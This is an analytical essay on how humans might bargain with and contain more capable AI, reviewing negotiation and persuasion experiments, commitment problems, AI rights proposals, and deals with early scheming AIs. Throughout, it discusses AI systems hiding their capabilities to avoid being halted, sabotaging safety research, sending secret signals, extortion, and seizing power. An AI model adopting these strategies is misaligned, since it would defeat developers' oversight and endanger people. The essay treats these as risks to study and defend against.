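History offers some evidence on whether such exceptions last. Assadi cites Russia, where industrial output fell by about 80 percent after the Bolsheviks confiscated most land and factories. This shows the damage done when nobody's property is safe, but it doesn't show what happens when there is an exception for one group. In India, the British let some royal houses keep their lands until 1948. In Tasmania, British colonists took everything, and Assadi accepts that this may have been rational, since the two societies had no shared legal system and the Tasmanians had no authorities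 to negotiate with.

The Cherokees are a harder case for Hanson's argument. They had treaties with the United States and had taken up the kind of farming that American policy encouraged. In 1832 the Supreme Court ruled in their favour against the state of Georgia, but the government still removed them to what is now Oklahoma. Assadi notes that other tribes then found American offers harder to take seriously, which worsened later wars. But white settlers did not start to fear for their own farms. Slavery also lasted for generations in the United States alongside secure property rights for white people. An exception to secure property rights can evidently be stable if everyone can see whom it covers.

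Assadi's more hopeful example is a man selling ice cream on a beach, who is safe from Amazon although it is vastly better organised. He is safe partly because the courts that protect him also protect everyone Amazon deals with, and nobody has singled out ice cream sellers as a separate group. Humans would be safer if they were equally hard to separate from AIs. They could use the same courts and contracts as AIs, own companies jointly with them, and avoid writing a separate legal code for AIs. A wide variety of AIs, and of combinations of human and machine, would also help.

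None of this would restrain a single AI stronger than everyone else combined. Assadi thinks there is a 5 to 10 percent chance of the kind of rapid self-improvement that could produce one, but calls the estimates behind such forecasts extremely noisy.

### An AI trained to keep its word

Developers could try to train an AI to be honest, so that it would count breaking a promise as a loss even if nobody found out. Humans would then have leverage over it that didn't depend on others watching. In Thompson's last case, where an AI pays in advance for zinc, nothing stops it from taking back the payment once the zinc exists, but an AI that kept its promises wouldn't do so.

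Honesty would make agreements last, but an honest AI that did not care about people would have no reason to promise them more than their leverage required. It might truthfully announce that it was about to take their land. It might also keep the letter of a promise while defeating its purpose, or build a successor that had made no promises. If it counted a broken promise as a loss of 50 units of value, it would break one whenever it stood to gain more than that, and a more capable AI would find more opportunities to do so.

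Good behaviour is also weak evidence of honesty. In the example with 20 towns, an unscrupulous AI pays the first 13 just as an honest one would, so after 13 payments the towns should still put the chance that it is honest at 1 percent. An AI that wanted to pass its developers' tests could behave in the same way.

A commenter on *Prefer Law to Values* asked why people who could build an AI to value obeying the law would not give it other good values too. Training an AI to keep promises is itself a limited form of alignment, because it changes what the AI wants. It could still be easier than full alignment, since developers would not need to specify everything that is good for humans. They could rely on deals with the AI even if its goals were very different from theirs. If the training also made the AI want to treat people fairly, people would have much less need to bargain with it.

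In *Chalmers Reply #2*, Hanson compares two ways of making later generations of AI safe. We could prove that they and all their successors will have benign values, or we could pay each generation to preserve particular loyalties and enforce the contracts. He thinks the second is easier and safer. It may well be easier, but somebody would have to be strong enough to enforce the contracts, or the AIs would have to want to keep them.

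### Observers the AI cannot see

Some people hope that an AI would spare humans to gain something from parties it could never meet. It might suspect that it was in a simulation whose makers would reward it for treating people well. Or it might expect distant civilisations to do something it valued if it spared the species that created it. The two sides would trade without communicating, each acting on its prediction of the other.

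Such a reward might not need to be large, since an AI would give up only about 4.5 ten-billionths of the sun's energy by leaving Earth its sunlight. If the AI thought it had a 1 percent chance of being in such a simulation, a reward worth about a hundred times what it gave up would be enough. Humans who survived the arrival of AI elsewhere might run the simulations and provide the rewards.

Nate Soares has raised several objections to these hopes. A trade of this kind works only if each side's choice depends on what the other would do, and humans can't see into an AI's mind well enough to make their choices depend on what it would do. There may also be too few survivors to compensate the AIs. If humans survived in one world out of a thousand, compensating the AIs in the other 999 for exactly what they gave up would take less than a millionth of the surviving world's energy. If humans survived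 in only one out of ten billion, it would take more energy than the surviving world has. And if strangers compensated the AIs instead, humans would survive because of charity rather than their own leverage.

The AI also couldn't tell what its unseen observers wanted. Some might reward it for sparing people, and others for something incompatible with that. It might decide that storing records of people's brains was enough to satisfy the first group. Assadi mentions that AIs might even use this kind of reasoning to coordinate against humans, but considers this possibility hard to assess.

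## Negotiating with a side that is more skilled and better informed

In the running example, an AI and humans divide 100 units, and without a deal the AI gets 60 and humans get 10. Any deal that both would accept gives humans between 10 and 40. Leverage determines the two ends of that range, and negotiating skill affects where in that range humans end up.

In *Game Over*, a legal essay on AI negotiators, Eidenmüller (2024) argues that the better-informed side can capture almost all the surplus from a deal. He expects large companies to go further and shift the range of deals both sides would accept, by improving their own alternatives and worsening the other side's. In 2022 Walmart began using a chatbot to renegotiate some supplier contracts. The chatbot offered a fixed menu, such as a longer notice period in return for a discount. It reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers, and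 Walmart saved 1.5 percent on average. This took little skill, because Walmart's size already let it make take-it-or-leave-it offers.

Most experiments with AI negotiators measure skill alone, since the experimenters fix what each side gets if the talks fail.

### What a better negotiator gains

In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic ran a market in which AI agents traded its employees' belongings. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how the company's model, Claude, interviewed 69 employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how their agents should behave. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals without checking with anyone.

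Four versions of the market ran in parallel. In two, Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. The agents in one of the all-Opus markets made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged real goods according to those deals.

Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more than Haiku did, and bought it for $2.45 less. Each difference is roughly a fifth of the $12 median price. One broken folding bike went to the same buyer for $65 when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

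People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, deals by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Seventeen of them preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that could easily be chance.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from their higher asking prices. The market was friendly and the participants were volunteers who worked together, so rival companies might have got different results.

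People can also get the worse deal when they bargain with an AI. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), business students bargained with GPT-5 at the end of a negotiation course. When they were selling a property and price was the only issue, the students got 39.7 percent of the surplus and GPT-5 got 60.3 percent. When they negotiated a job offer with several issues, the students got 53.8 percent, which was not significantly different from half. The exercises themselves may explain part of the contrast, because the students had just been coached for the second kind of negotiation and were always the sellers in the first.

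If an AI took 60.3 percent of the surplus in the running example, humans would get about 22 units instead of the 25 they get from an even split. They would lose the same amount if the AI bargained no better than humans but could cut what humans get without a deal from 10 units to about 4.

### Patience, blunders and unused leverage

In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A manufacturer bargained with a retailer, and only the retailer knew whether demand would be high or low. They had ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a payment, and both got nothing if they failed. Each round of delay cut a side's profit by between a tenth and six tenths, and the prompts gave both agents the rate for each side.

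In the main set of negotiations, each model bargained with a copy of itself. Retailers got 71 percent of the surplus when the manufacturer was impatient and 40 percent when the retailer was. The theoretical benchmark, which rewards patience as Rubinstein's model does, predicted 91 and 13 percent, so the models split the surplus much more evenly than predicted.

The design explained just 15 percent of the variation in shares. Of that 15 percent, announced patience accounted for 90 percent and the model's capability for only 8 percent. Much of the other 85 percent was due to chance or to differences between the three companies' models, which this calculation left out.

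Capability did much more to prevent blunders. The weakest group of models agreed to a deal that lost money for one side in 19.2 percent of negotiations, despite instructions in their prompts to refuse such deals. The middle group did so in 0.6 percent, and the flagship models never did. Two older models that do not reason step by step made nearly all of these mistakes.

A capable model could still be a poor seller. When Alibaba's flagship, Qwen3-Max, sold to the flagships of OpenAI and Google, it kept only 27 percent of the surplus, and three of its deals lost money for one side. Among OpenAI's own models, the stronger one did better as both buyer and seller. A far more capable AI could find and remove a weakness like Qwen3-Max's by practising against copies of itself, so people may not be able to count on it having one.

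Some models have also failed to use the leverage they had. In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) simulated the sale of a house for which the seller would accept as little as $225,000 and the buyer would pay up to $235,000. The six versions of the sale differed in which side had good alternatives and which was short of time. When the prompt described the house and the market, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 whether the seller's position was strong or weak. In an ordinary version of the same sale, people settled at around $230,000.

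These models were small and are now old. Liang and Xu's models did respond to time pressure, perhaps because their prompts put it into a formula instead of describing it. An AI that overlooked leverage would be less likely to exploit people's weaknesses but harder to deter, since a threat to cut off its electricity works only if it takes the threat into account. A far more capable AI would probably notice both people's weaknesses and their threats.

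People bargain a little differently with AI than with other people. In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026), 78 people in a laboratory in Osaka divided 100 points with another person or with GPT-5.4. Refusing an offer could lose both players points, because each further round cut the first player's points by 40 percent and the second player's by 60 percent. People offered the AI 38.2 points on average, compared with 41.7 for a person. They accepted offers of less than half the points about equally often from either, 86.0 percent of the time from the AI and 85.3 percent from a person.

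Acceptance rose to 97.6 percent when the AI's earnings could go to another participant. Participants had to infer this, because the experimenters told them only that their own payment might depend on an AI's earnings. Concern for others is therefore a likely explanation, but not the only one. The AI also offered 40 points almost every time, so the result is weak evidence of how people would respond to an offer of 10. Still, if the effect is real, it would weaken costly refusal, because an AI could make its low offers harder to turn down by paying part of its income into a pension fund.

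### Changing what people believe

If humans would get 10 by refusing a deal, they are safe from accepting less only as long as they know that. If an AI convinces them that they would get only 2, they may accept 5. That would be the same kind of mistake the models made when they signed loss-making contracts.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on AI persuasion, from four experiments covering 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI trying to persuade them, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000.

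The AI beat every group. The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They also tested an AI that had to write messages of human length at human speed.

| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds per reply | Points less persuasive than the unrestricted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
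| Elite debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI at human length and speed | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| Unrestricted AI | 294 | under 1 | – |

The AI's advantage seems to have come mainly from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when it had to write like a human. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones did, and people were hardly more likely to feel lied to when more of the claims were false. The AI was also better at getting people to act. In the last experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. A chat with the AI increased the average donation by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for a chat with a professional fundraiser.

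A human negotiator would be harder to persuade than these participants, who were talking to a stranger about policies in a paid survey. Negotiators expect the other side to mislead them, and they have files and colleagues to consult. The voters or legislators who have to approve the deal may be easier to persuade. Of the people who started out opposed to a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to the different groups of humans. An AI that failed to persuade a country's negotiators could instead talk to millions of the country's voters at once.

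### Equal protection away from the table

All these experiments involve fairly modest differences in skill between parties with equal protection. An employee whose agent haggled badly in Project Deal lost a few dollars, but nobody could take a snowboard that its owner had not agreed to sell. Opus also could not make failing to reach a deal worse for an employee represented by Haiku.

A far more capable AI might use its skill mostly outside the talks. It could look for substitutes for human work, or find out which member of a coalition was closest to making its own deal. The few percentage points that separate the results of today's negotiators are therefore a poor guide to how much people could lose. The defences below can keep people from giving away what their leverage could have won them, but they cannot create leverage.

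### Mandates and restricted channels

A government could fix in advance the worst terms its negotiators may accept. Schelling valued such limits because they put pressure on the other side. They also protect the government that sets them, because an AI gains nothing by persuading negotiators to accept worse terms if they have no authority to do so.

Experiments on AI agents suggest that an instruction alone is a weak form of mandate. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) gave buying agents a budget and selling agents a wholesale cost, and told them to reject any deal outside these limits. Some buyers overspent and some sellers sold at a loss. Buyers with generous budgets also gave in sooner, despite instructions to get the lowest possible price. More recent models are more reliable. In the *PieArena* experiments by Zhu and colleagues, most models almost never accepted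 less than they could get by walking away, and even the worst avoided doing so in 95 percent of cases. It would still be safer for someone outside the talks to enforce the limit, such as a bank that refuses payments above it. None of these experiments tested a mandate on human negotiators facing an AI.

A mandate can also set how patient a negotiator should be. Liang and Xu varied the patience in an agent's prompt while holding its owner's real cost of delay fixed. When each round of delay cost the owner 30 percent, seven of the nine models earned more as sellers if their prompts put the cost at only 10 percent. A government could try something similar by appointing negotiators who don't face an election soon. But the agents in the experiment accepted the announced patience as fact, whereas a capable AI would look at how long the country's hospitals could actually hold out.

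Stronger evidence supports restricting what an AI can write. Limiting the AI to writing as much and as fast as a human eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters, while practice had not. However, that experiment tested persuasion rather than bargaining, and a much more capable AI might keep its advantage even when limited to fifty words.

Allowing only numerical offers has mixed results. When Liang and Xu removed all conversation, the shares of five models did not detectably change, and the shares of the other four moved in different directions. Fu and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Chen and Huang in which people played retailers bargaining with AI suppliers. The results mostly resembled bargaining between people. But when the two sides could exchange only structured offers and the retailers bore the risk of unsold stock, the AI suppliers got higher prices. Removing conversation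 prevents the AI from flooding people with claims, but the outcome then depends largely on calculation.

Short messages may therefore be better than none, especially if each factual claim has to come with evidence. In *PieArena*, models tended to lie more when price was the only issue. One model's rate of lying rose from 6 to 47 percent, according to the AI judges that rated the transcripts. This is probably because nobody can check what sellers say about their costs or other offers. Models that lied more than their opponents also got slightly larger shares. None of these restrictions would stop an AI from making its case directly to the public.

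### Automatic checks and slow approval

In 79 percent of the loss-making deals in Liang and Xu's main experiment, the retailer got the arithmetic wrong and agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. Suppose a retailer sells a product for $60 and expects to sell about 40 units. It can expect to earn at most about $2,400, however many units it orders, so it should not pay $2,500 for 60 units. A simple program could catch this mistake before anyone signed. Liang and Xu recommend such checks for weaker models but deliberately left them out of the experiment, so they did not test whether the checks would prevent these losses.

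Such a check would be harder to set up for humans dealing with an AI, because they would need a reliable estimate of how they would do without a deal. If the AI supplied that estimate, it could make almost any offer pass. A city that had practised living without AI-run buses would have its own figures. Even a perfect check would only reject deals that are worse than no deal. If humans would get 10 without a deal, the check would approve a deal worth 11, even though they could have got 25.

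Approving a treaty slowly gives persuasion time to wear off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people five to ten months after they had talked to an AI, its effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If a legislature had to vote twice, half a year apart, that influence would be much weaker by the second vote. But the participants had talked to the AI only a few times, and an AI that wanted a treaty approved could keep talking to voters until the day of the vote.

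A side that takes longer to answer each offer tends to get worse terms. Humans could reduce this disadvantage by letting their negotiators reply quickly during the talks and saving the long delay for the final text, when the AI would also have to wait for its gains. Nobody has tested such an arrangement against an AI, and it would help little in an emergency that the AI could prolong.

### An adviser of one's own

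An obvious way to deal with a more skilled opponent is to get equally skilled help. Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave 243 people three kinds of AI help in a trading game. They played in groups of three, swapping coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. In one game an adviser suggested each move, in another a coach commented on moves the players had drafted, and in the third players could let a delegate move for them. The same model provided all three, and players could always ignore the help.

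The adviser was the most popular choice, picked by 44 percent, while 19 percent picked the delegate. One participant liked the adviser because "I still have full control". But groups with the adviser did no better than groups in an earlier experiment without AI. Groups that could use the delegate captured about 62 percent of the possible gains, compared with 54 percent without AI, although this difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

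People often didn't ask for advice, and they changed 29 percent of the offers the adviser suggested, more often making them smaller than larger. After hearing from the coach, they stuck to 96 percent of their decisions to accept or refuse an offer. They may have been too rushed to think about the advice, since each turn lasted a minute and the AI took about ten seconds to respond. A government with weeks to study its adviser's proposals might use them better.

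Zhu and colleagues suggest letting a delegate act unless its user vetoes the move within a set time. That seems reasonable for trading chips. In talks with a far more capable AI, it would be dangerous unless people could trust the delegate, and they would have little basis for that trust. A delegate able to recognize such an opponent's tactics would be too capable for people to check, and if it was a copy of the opponent's model, it might have the same goals. People in Project Deal didn't notice when their agent was weak, and people would be even less likely to notice an agent secretly working for the other side.

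Trial negotiations would help people judge an adviser's competence. Liang and Xu recommend testing the exact pair of models that will face each other, since a model's results against its own copies are little help in predicting how it will do against another company's model. Trials are less useful for judging loyalty, because an adviser could behave well until the stakes were high enough, or hide how capable it was.

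For some tasks, people could use a simpler tool. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) compared people and language models with a statistical program in the trading game used in *Choose Your Agent*. The program captured 74 to 80 percent of the possible gains, while people and GPT-4o captured 54 to 69 percent. A program like this has no aims of its own, and experts can read its code. But it needs a game with fixed rules and only a few things to trade, and it could not work out what a treaty clause would mean in ten years.

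For larger questions, people could ask a capable adviser for proposals they can judge themselves. In the earlier example with three issues, humans might have given up B and C for A without thinking of giving up only B. Once an adviser suggested the smaller trade, they could easily see that it was better because it let them keep C. They still couldn't be sure that the adviser wasn't withholding an even better package. Asking several advisers from different developers would make that less likely, unless the advisers had reason to withhold the same things.

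## Agreements made before the balance of power shifts

Humans may never again be as strong relative to AI as they are now, so it makes sense for them to settle terms early. But if they expect the AI to become much stronger, they also have reason to doubt that it will keep those terms. It could ignore even an excellent agreement once it no longer had to care how humans would respond.

### A deal that both sides want but cannot make

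Suppose humans can halt AI development, which would leave them and the AI with 50 units of value each. If development continues, there will be 300 to divide, but the AI will be so strong by then that it will leave humans only 30. Humans would lose 20 by continuing, so they halt, and the extra 200 is never created.

If the AI could bind itself to leave humans 60, humans would get 10 more than by halting development, and the AI would get 240 instead of 50. But once humans can no longer halt development, the AI can keep another 30 by breaking its promise. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. James Fearon used it in 1995 to help explain why states fight wars when a peaceful settlement would leave both better off, and Robert Powell developed the idea in 2006. A declining state may attack a rising one that sincerely offers good terms, because it can't count on the rising state to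 honor them later.

A bigger promise helps less than it seems to. If humans think the AI will keep its word with probability *q*, a promise of 60 is worth 30 + 30*q* to them, so they will continue only if *q* is above two thirds. With a promise of 150, *q* only has to be above one sixth, but the AI would gain 120 by breaking the promise, so humans would have more reason to doubt it.

The opposite problem arises if the AI provides benefits in advance. If it gave humans disease cures worth 25, they would have 55 by continuing and 75 by halting. They would take the cures and halt, so an AI that foresaw this wouldn't give them the cures.

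Mohseni proves a general version of this result, in which humans halt whenever the later agreement would give them less than the present one. If the AI can bind itself to a later share, they halt only when no later share would be better for both sides.

In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable, and its later independence and bargaining power vary. If the AI does not care about humans, humans halt wastefully in 65 percent of cases. If it gives human welfare a weight of 0.8 out of 1, this rises to 86 percent, because such an AI leaves humans all the resources at first, which gives them more to lose. Wasteful halting disappears only once the weight passes about 0.995. The figures depend on the chosen parameters, but they show how an AI that cares quite a lot about people could meet more resistance than one that does not care.

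### Hiding how capable it is

Humans can halt development in time only if they know how capable the AI has become. Suppose being allowed to continue is worth 100 to a highly capable AI, and humans would halt it if they knew what it could do. If their tests detect 30 percent of AIs that hide their abilities, hiding is worth 70 on average. So the AI will hide its abilities as long as the drawbacks of hiding add up to less than 70.

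In Mohseni's model, both an AI that cares about humans and one that doesn't have reason to hide their abilities, because both want to continue operating. If so, a low test score doesn't show that an AI is weak, and hiding its abilities doesn't show that it is hostile. Researchers have already gotten language models to deliberately underperform on capability tests.

Humans will keep trusting low scores only while highly capable AIs are fairly rare. If humans gain 10 from a weak AI and lose 20 on average from a highly capable one, the highly capable share must stay below about 42 percent. Above that, humans no longer trust low scores enough to continue every time.

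Developers could also train the AI to dislike deception. If hiding its abilities lowered its payoff by more than 70, the AI would reveal them even if humans would then halt it. Mohseni instead recommends not basing the decision to halt on capability alone. Humans could also track how much of the work of making chips and running power stations still requires people, since an AI would probably find it harder to conceal a robot factory than to get some test answers wrong on purpose.

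### Why the transition could lead to war

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein argues that two common causes of war, information failures and commitment problems, are especially likely between humans and AI. The argument concerns AI roughly as powerful as humans, because a vastly stronger side would lose too little in a war to need a settlement. It therefore applies best to the period when humans would be trying to secure lasting terms.

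Suppose a war over 100 units would destroy 20 of them and the winner would take the rest. If each side has an even chance of winning, each expects 40 from war, so both would prefer any peaceful split that gives each more than 40. But if each thinks it has a 70 percent chance of winning, each expects 56, and no split of 100 can satisfy both. In this example, peace is impossible whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125 percent.

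Goldstein gives several reasons to expect such disagreement. A score on a multiple-choice test does little to predict an AI's chance of winning a war, and there has never been a war between humans and AI to learn from. Leaders who think of AI as a docile tool may assume they cannot lose. Both sides also have reason to bluff.

Uncertainty alone would not cause a war, since two equally unsure parties could still agree on each side's odds of winning. A far more capable AI would probably judge its chances well, so most of the overconfidence might be among humans. But to correct that overconfidence, the AI would have to show its strength, which could lead humans to halt it.

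The commitment problem is harder to solve because AI can gain power quickly. Developers make AI more capable by using more data and computation, and some abilities appear suddenly. Progress could also accelerate if AI systems improve their successors. Goldstein compares this with Iraq's nuclear programme. Its success would have shifted the balance of power abruptly, so Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

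Some agreements would themselves shift the balance of power. An AI would become weaker in every later negotiation if it accepted an off-switch, and a little stronger if humans let it improve itself a little. The Golan Heights posed a similar problem in 1967, because whoever held the high ground would gain a military advantage.

A war with an AI might also be harder to limit than one between humans. Human enemies can often spare each other's cities without a formal agreement, because each has cities to lose. An AI might have no cities or civilians, and its data centres might be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating equivalents, such as by matching each human city with a group of the AI's computers, or by giving AI systems their own territory, perhaps in Antarctica. Equivalent targets could give both sides something to protect, but a territory would also give the AI a place to build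 power stations and factories beyond human control.

All these reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how likely a war would be. Research on human conflict gives some support to the doubt about promises. Cebul and colleagues argue that greater power makes a state's threats more credible and its assurances of restraint less so. They support this with a survey experiment in which Americans considered a hypothetical dispute with China. They recommend that powerful states build a reputation for restraint. An AI could try to do the same, but its restraint would reassure people only if it had passed up safe and profitable chances to exploit them.

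### Moving in small steps

Fearon argued in 1996 that rational parties may be able to keep the peace if power shifts gradually. Suppose the AI's growth would reduce what humans can secure from 50 to 30, in ten steps of 2. After each step, the AI gives them something worth 3 that it can't take back, such as vaccinations. At the end, humans can still secure 30 and have received another 30, for the same total of 60 as under a binding promise. If the AI stops giving, humans can halt its further development, having lost only 2 since they last received something.

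This plan is weak at its last step. The AI has no reason to make the tenth payment, so humans will not allow the tenth step. With no tenth step to gain, the AI has no reason to make the ninth payment either, and the plan fails in this way back to the first step, as the chain store's threats did in the example with 20 towns. The plan works better if nobody knows which step will be the last.

Paying in steps also requires humans to notice each step and be able to stop before the next. An AI that hid its progress could take several steps for one payment. A sudden jump in ability could leave humans unable to halt anything, and the payments might then stop. Goldstein's proposal to cap the growth of AI capabilities would help by giving humans time to test each new system and collect what the AI owed them.

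### Giving AIs something to lose

*AI Rights for Human Safety*, by Salib and Goldstein, proposes letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue in order to make peace more profitable. It first describes what might happen without these rights, when an AI company can shut down or retrain any AI whose goals differ from the company's. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first, and a human attack includes shutting the AI down, retraining it or taking total control of it.

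| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and get a payoff of 1,000 each instead of the 3,000 each would get if neither attacked. A contract not to attack wouldn't help, because a successful attack would leave no court to enforce it. Giving AIs a right not to be deleted wouldn't help much either. Humans would give something up every time they respected that right, so AIs would expect them to abandon it.

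Ordinary trade benefits both sides. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a contract of that size. Salib and Goldstein assume that each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, so after 1,667 trades each has gained 5,001, more than it could get by attacking.

| | Humans attack | Humans trade |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
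| AI trades | 0, 5,000 | more than 5,000 each |

Once AIs have the rights, each side does best to trade if it expects the other to trade, but still does best to attack if it expects an attack. Peace therefore depends on what each side expects of the other. Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early, while humans could still make AIs work for nothing, because giving up that power would show that humans meant to cooperate.

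The calculation leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein write that including it would generally just mean more trades are needed, but this holds only if discounting is mild. With a discount factor δ for each trade, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which exceeds 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. With one trade a day, peace lasts only if the AI discounts the future by less than about 20 percent a year. An AI that expected its developer to replace it within two years might prefer to attack. More valuable trades would make peace easier to sustain. If each trade brought the AI 30 instead of 3, it could discount ten times as much per trade.

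Patience does not help if the AI gains nothing from trade. Salib and Goldstein accept this and exclude from their argument AIs that need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them. They write that "we are dead either way" if such an AI is the first that humans consider for rights.

A less powerful AI could also use its property to become that powerful. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs from buying weapons or political influence and from improving themselves without human oversight. They would also require AIs to report how they use computing power. Fines could enforce these rules, since AIs would have property to lose. The fines would need to reflect how much a violation helped an AI escape control, even if the violation had not yet hurt anyone.

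These rules address the right danger, but an AI would have a strong reason to evade them. Salib and Goldstein also think humans would readily override AI rights if AIs did something frightening. That should reassure people who worry about granting rights too soon, but it gives an AI less reason to rely on those rights.

### Paying early AIs for help

Humans could also make deals with AIs that are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* proposes paying such AIs to help make later, more dangerous ones safe. A schemer is an AI that hides goals its developers did not intend and plans strategically to achieve them. In Redwood's example, set in 2028, a schemer automates a company's software engineering. It quietly sabotages safety research but never finds a good opportunity to seize power. Nine months later, the company deploys a more capable AI, which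 eventually finds one.

The first AI could have shown its developers how it was deceiving them, stopped the sabotage, and reported security holes or secret signals between AIs. In return, the company could have put money in a fund for any harmless purpose the AI valued. The AI might have wanted to support a charity or buy computing time to think about its own goals.

An early AI might accept a deal with humans because its other prospects are poor. Its successor will probably have different goals, and the early AI might not be able to change them in secret, since its own developers, working openly, failed to give it the goals they wanted. A later AI might reward the early one for helping with a takeover, but the two cannot negotiate before the later one exists.

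Suppose sabotage gives the early AI a 1 percent chance of an outcome it values at 100, so sabotage is worth 1. Humans offer to pay it 5 later if they are still in control. If the AI thinks humans have a 60 percent chance of staying in control and, if they do, a 40 percent chance of paying, the offer is worth 1.2 and the AI should accept. If it puts the chance of payment at only 20 percent, humans must offer more than 8.3. Redwood warns that implausibly generous offers could arouse suspicion. By helping, the AI would also raise the chance that humans stay in control, and therefore the chance that it gets paid.

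### Why an AI might doubt a human promise

Humans are the stronger side in these deals, so the AI has reason to doubt their assurances. Humans can train it on invented documents, send it fake messages and make it forget the negotiation. If it admits to having hostile goals, they can use the confession to retrain it and then withhold what they promised. The AI cannot own a bank account or go to court, and a future manager or government could cancel a company's promises.

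Redwood suggests setting up a foundation whose trustees would represent the AI's interests. The company would pay the foundation, so the AI would have to trust the trustees more than the company. Naming them publicly would let the AI consider their records. Most of the money would stay invested until humans had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The law isn't designed for AI clients, so much would depend on choosing trustees who took the job seriously.

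Honesty is harder to arrange, because developers often tell AIs things that aren't true, especially in safety tests. A complete ban on lying would make some of these tests impossible. Redwood proposes a narrower rule, under which developers would never lie in messages carrying a special marker that only they could produce. The AI would still have to believe the rule was real, though it might have learned about it from training data the developers chose. An AI that did AI research might be able to judge how hard the evidence would be to fake. If faking it would take more resources than honouring the deal, the AI could reasonably believe the offer.

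Even agreeing to negotiate could reveal that an AI has hostile goals, since a well-behaved AI might have nothing to offer in return. Developers could therefore tell every AI to negotiate as if it had hostile goals, so that taking part revealed nothing about its actual goals. An AI would then reveal hostile goals only if it accepted an offer.

### Deals that finish soon

In 2026, some researchers argued that humans and AIs could avoid much of this distrust by choosing deals that both sides can complete quickly. For example, an AI might prove that it has been underperforming on a test and immediately receive computing time to use as it likes. Humans can check the proof, and the AI can use the time before anyone takes it away.

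| What the AI offers | When humans can check it |
|---|---|
| Proof that it has been deceiving them | At once |
| A security hole | At once |
| Better safety research | Perhaps years later |
| A promise not to seize power | Only once it can no longer do so |

A company can pay an AI out of its own budget, but it has no authority to promise a share of humanity's distant future, which might be the only thing an ambitious AI wants. There may also be little time for deals. As long as developers can control an AI completely, they have no need to pay it, and a rapid advance could soon produce one that wants more than they can offer.

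Quick deals also secure information more easily than lasting protection. An AI's confession might persuade a company to delay its next AI, but the next AI would not be bound by the first one's agreements. Such deals are most valuable if humans use what they learn while they can still halt or redesign the later system.

### Rewarding bad behaviour

An AI that developers have already trained did not choose its goals in the hope of being paid, which weakens the objection that paying a hostile AI rewards it for having hostile goals. But a harmless AI might claim to be dangerous to get paid. Redwood's likely answer is to pay only AIs that were actually scheming and can help, though this would leave well-behaved AIs with nothing. Redwood also considers making some deals with a wider range of AIs.

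Extortion is a more serious danger. Suppose an AI can do 20 units of damage and demands 10 to stop. Paying saves humans 10 units, but it gives later AIs that learn about the payment a reason to prepare similar threats. Paying an AI to report a security hole is like rewarding an informant, but paying it to stop sabotaging research is more like paying a ransom.

Developers could reduce this danger by fixing the rewards in advance and never giving an AI a larger reward for doing more harm. They could also offer the same reward to any AI that found a serious flaw in itself or another system, so that an honest AI could gain as much as one that committed sabotage. But these rules would be hard to keep if an AI threatened a hospital and asked for very little.

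### Who will enforce the terms

A later AI might not consider itself bound by agreements humans made with an earlier one. Humans could require each AI to build successors that would honour its agreements, but they would have to be able to inspect those successors. A later AI that took over could also seize the foundation's money, leaving the early AI unpaid. An AI that expected to become obsolete might respect its predecessors' contracts so that its successors would respect its own, but an AI that expected to stay in charge would lack that reason.

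In the example with 300 units, the AI gains 30 by breaking its promise of 60. It could make the promise believable by depositing 35 with somebody who would return it only after humans had received their 60. The AI would then have 240 if it kept the promise and 235 if it broke it. This works only if the AI cannot take the deposit back by force. A court might protect the deposit from a moderately strong AI, and a group of rival AIs might protect it from a stronger one, but nobody could protect it from an AI stronger than all the others combined.

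Mohseni makes a similar point about laws meant to last after humans lose their leverage. Either another AI enforces them, and then its attitude to humans matters, or the more capable AI has a constraint built into it, which is a form of alignment. Either could work, but humans would have to get the enforcer's goals or the constraint right before they lost the ability to correct mistakes.

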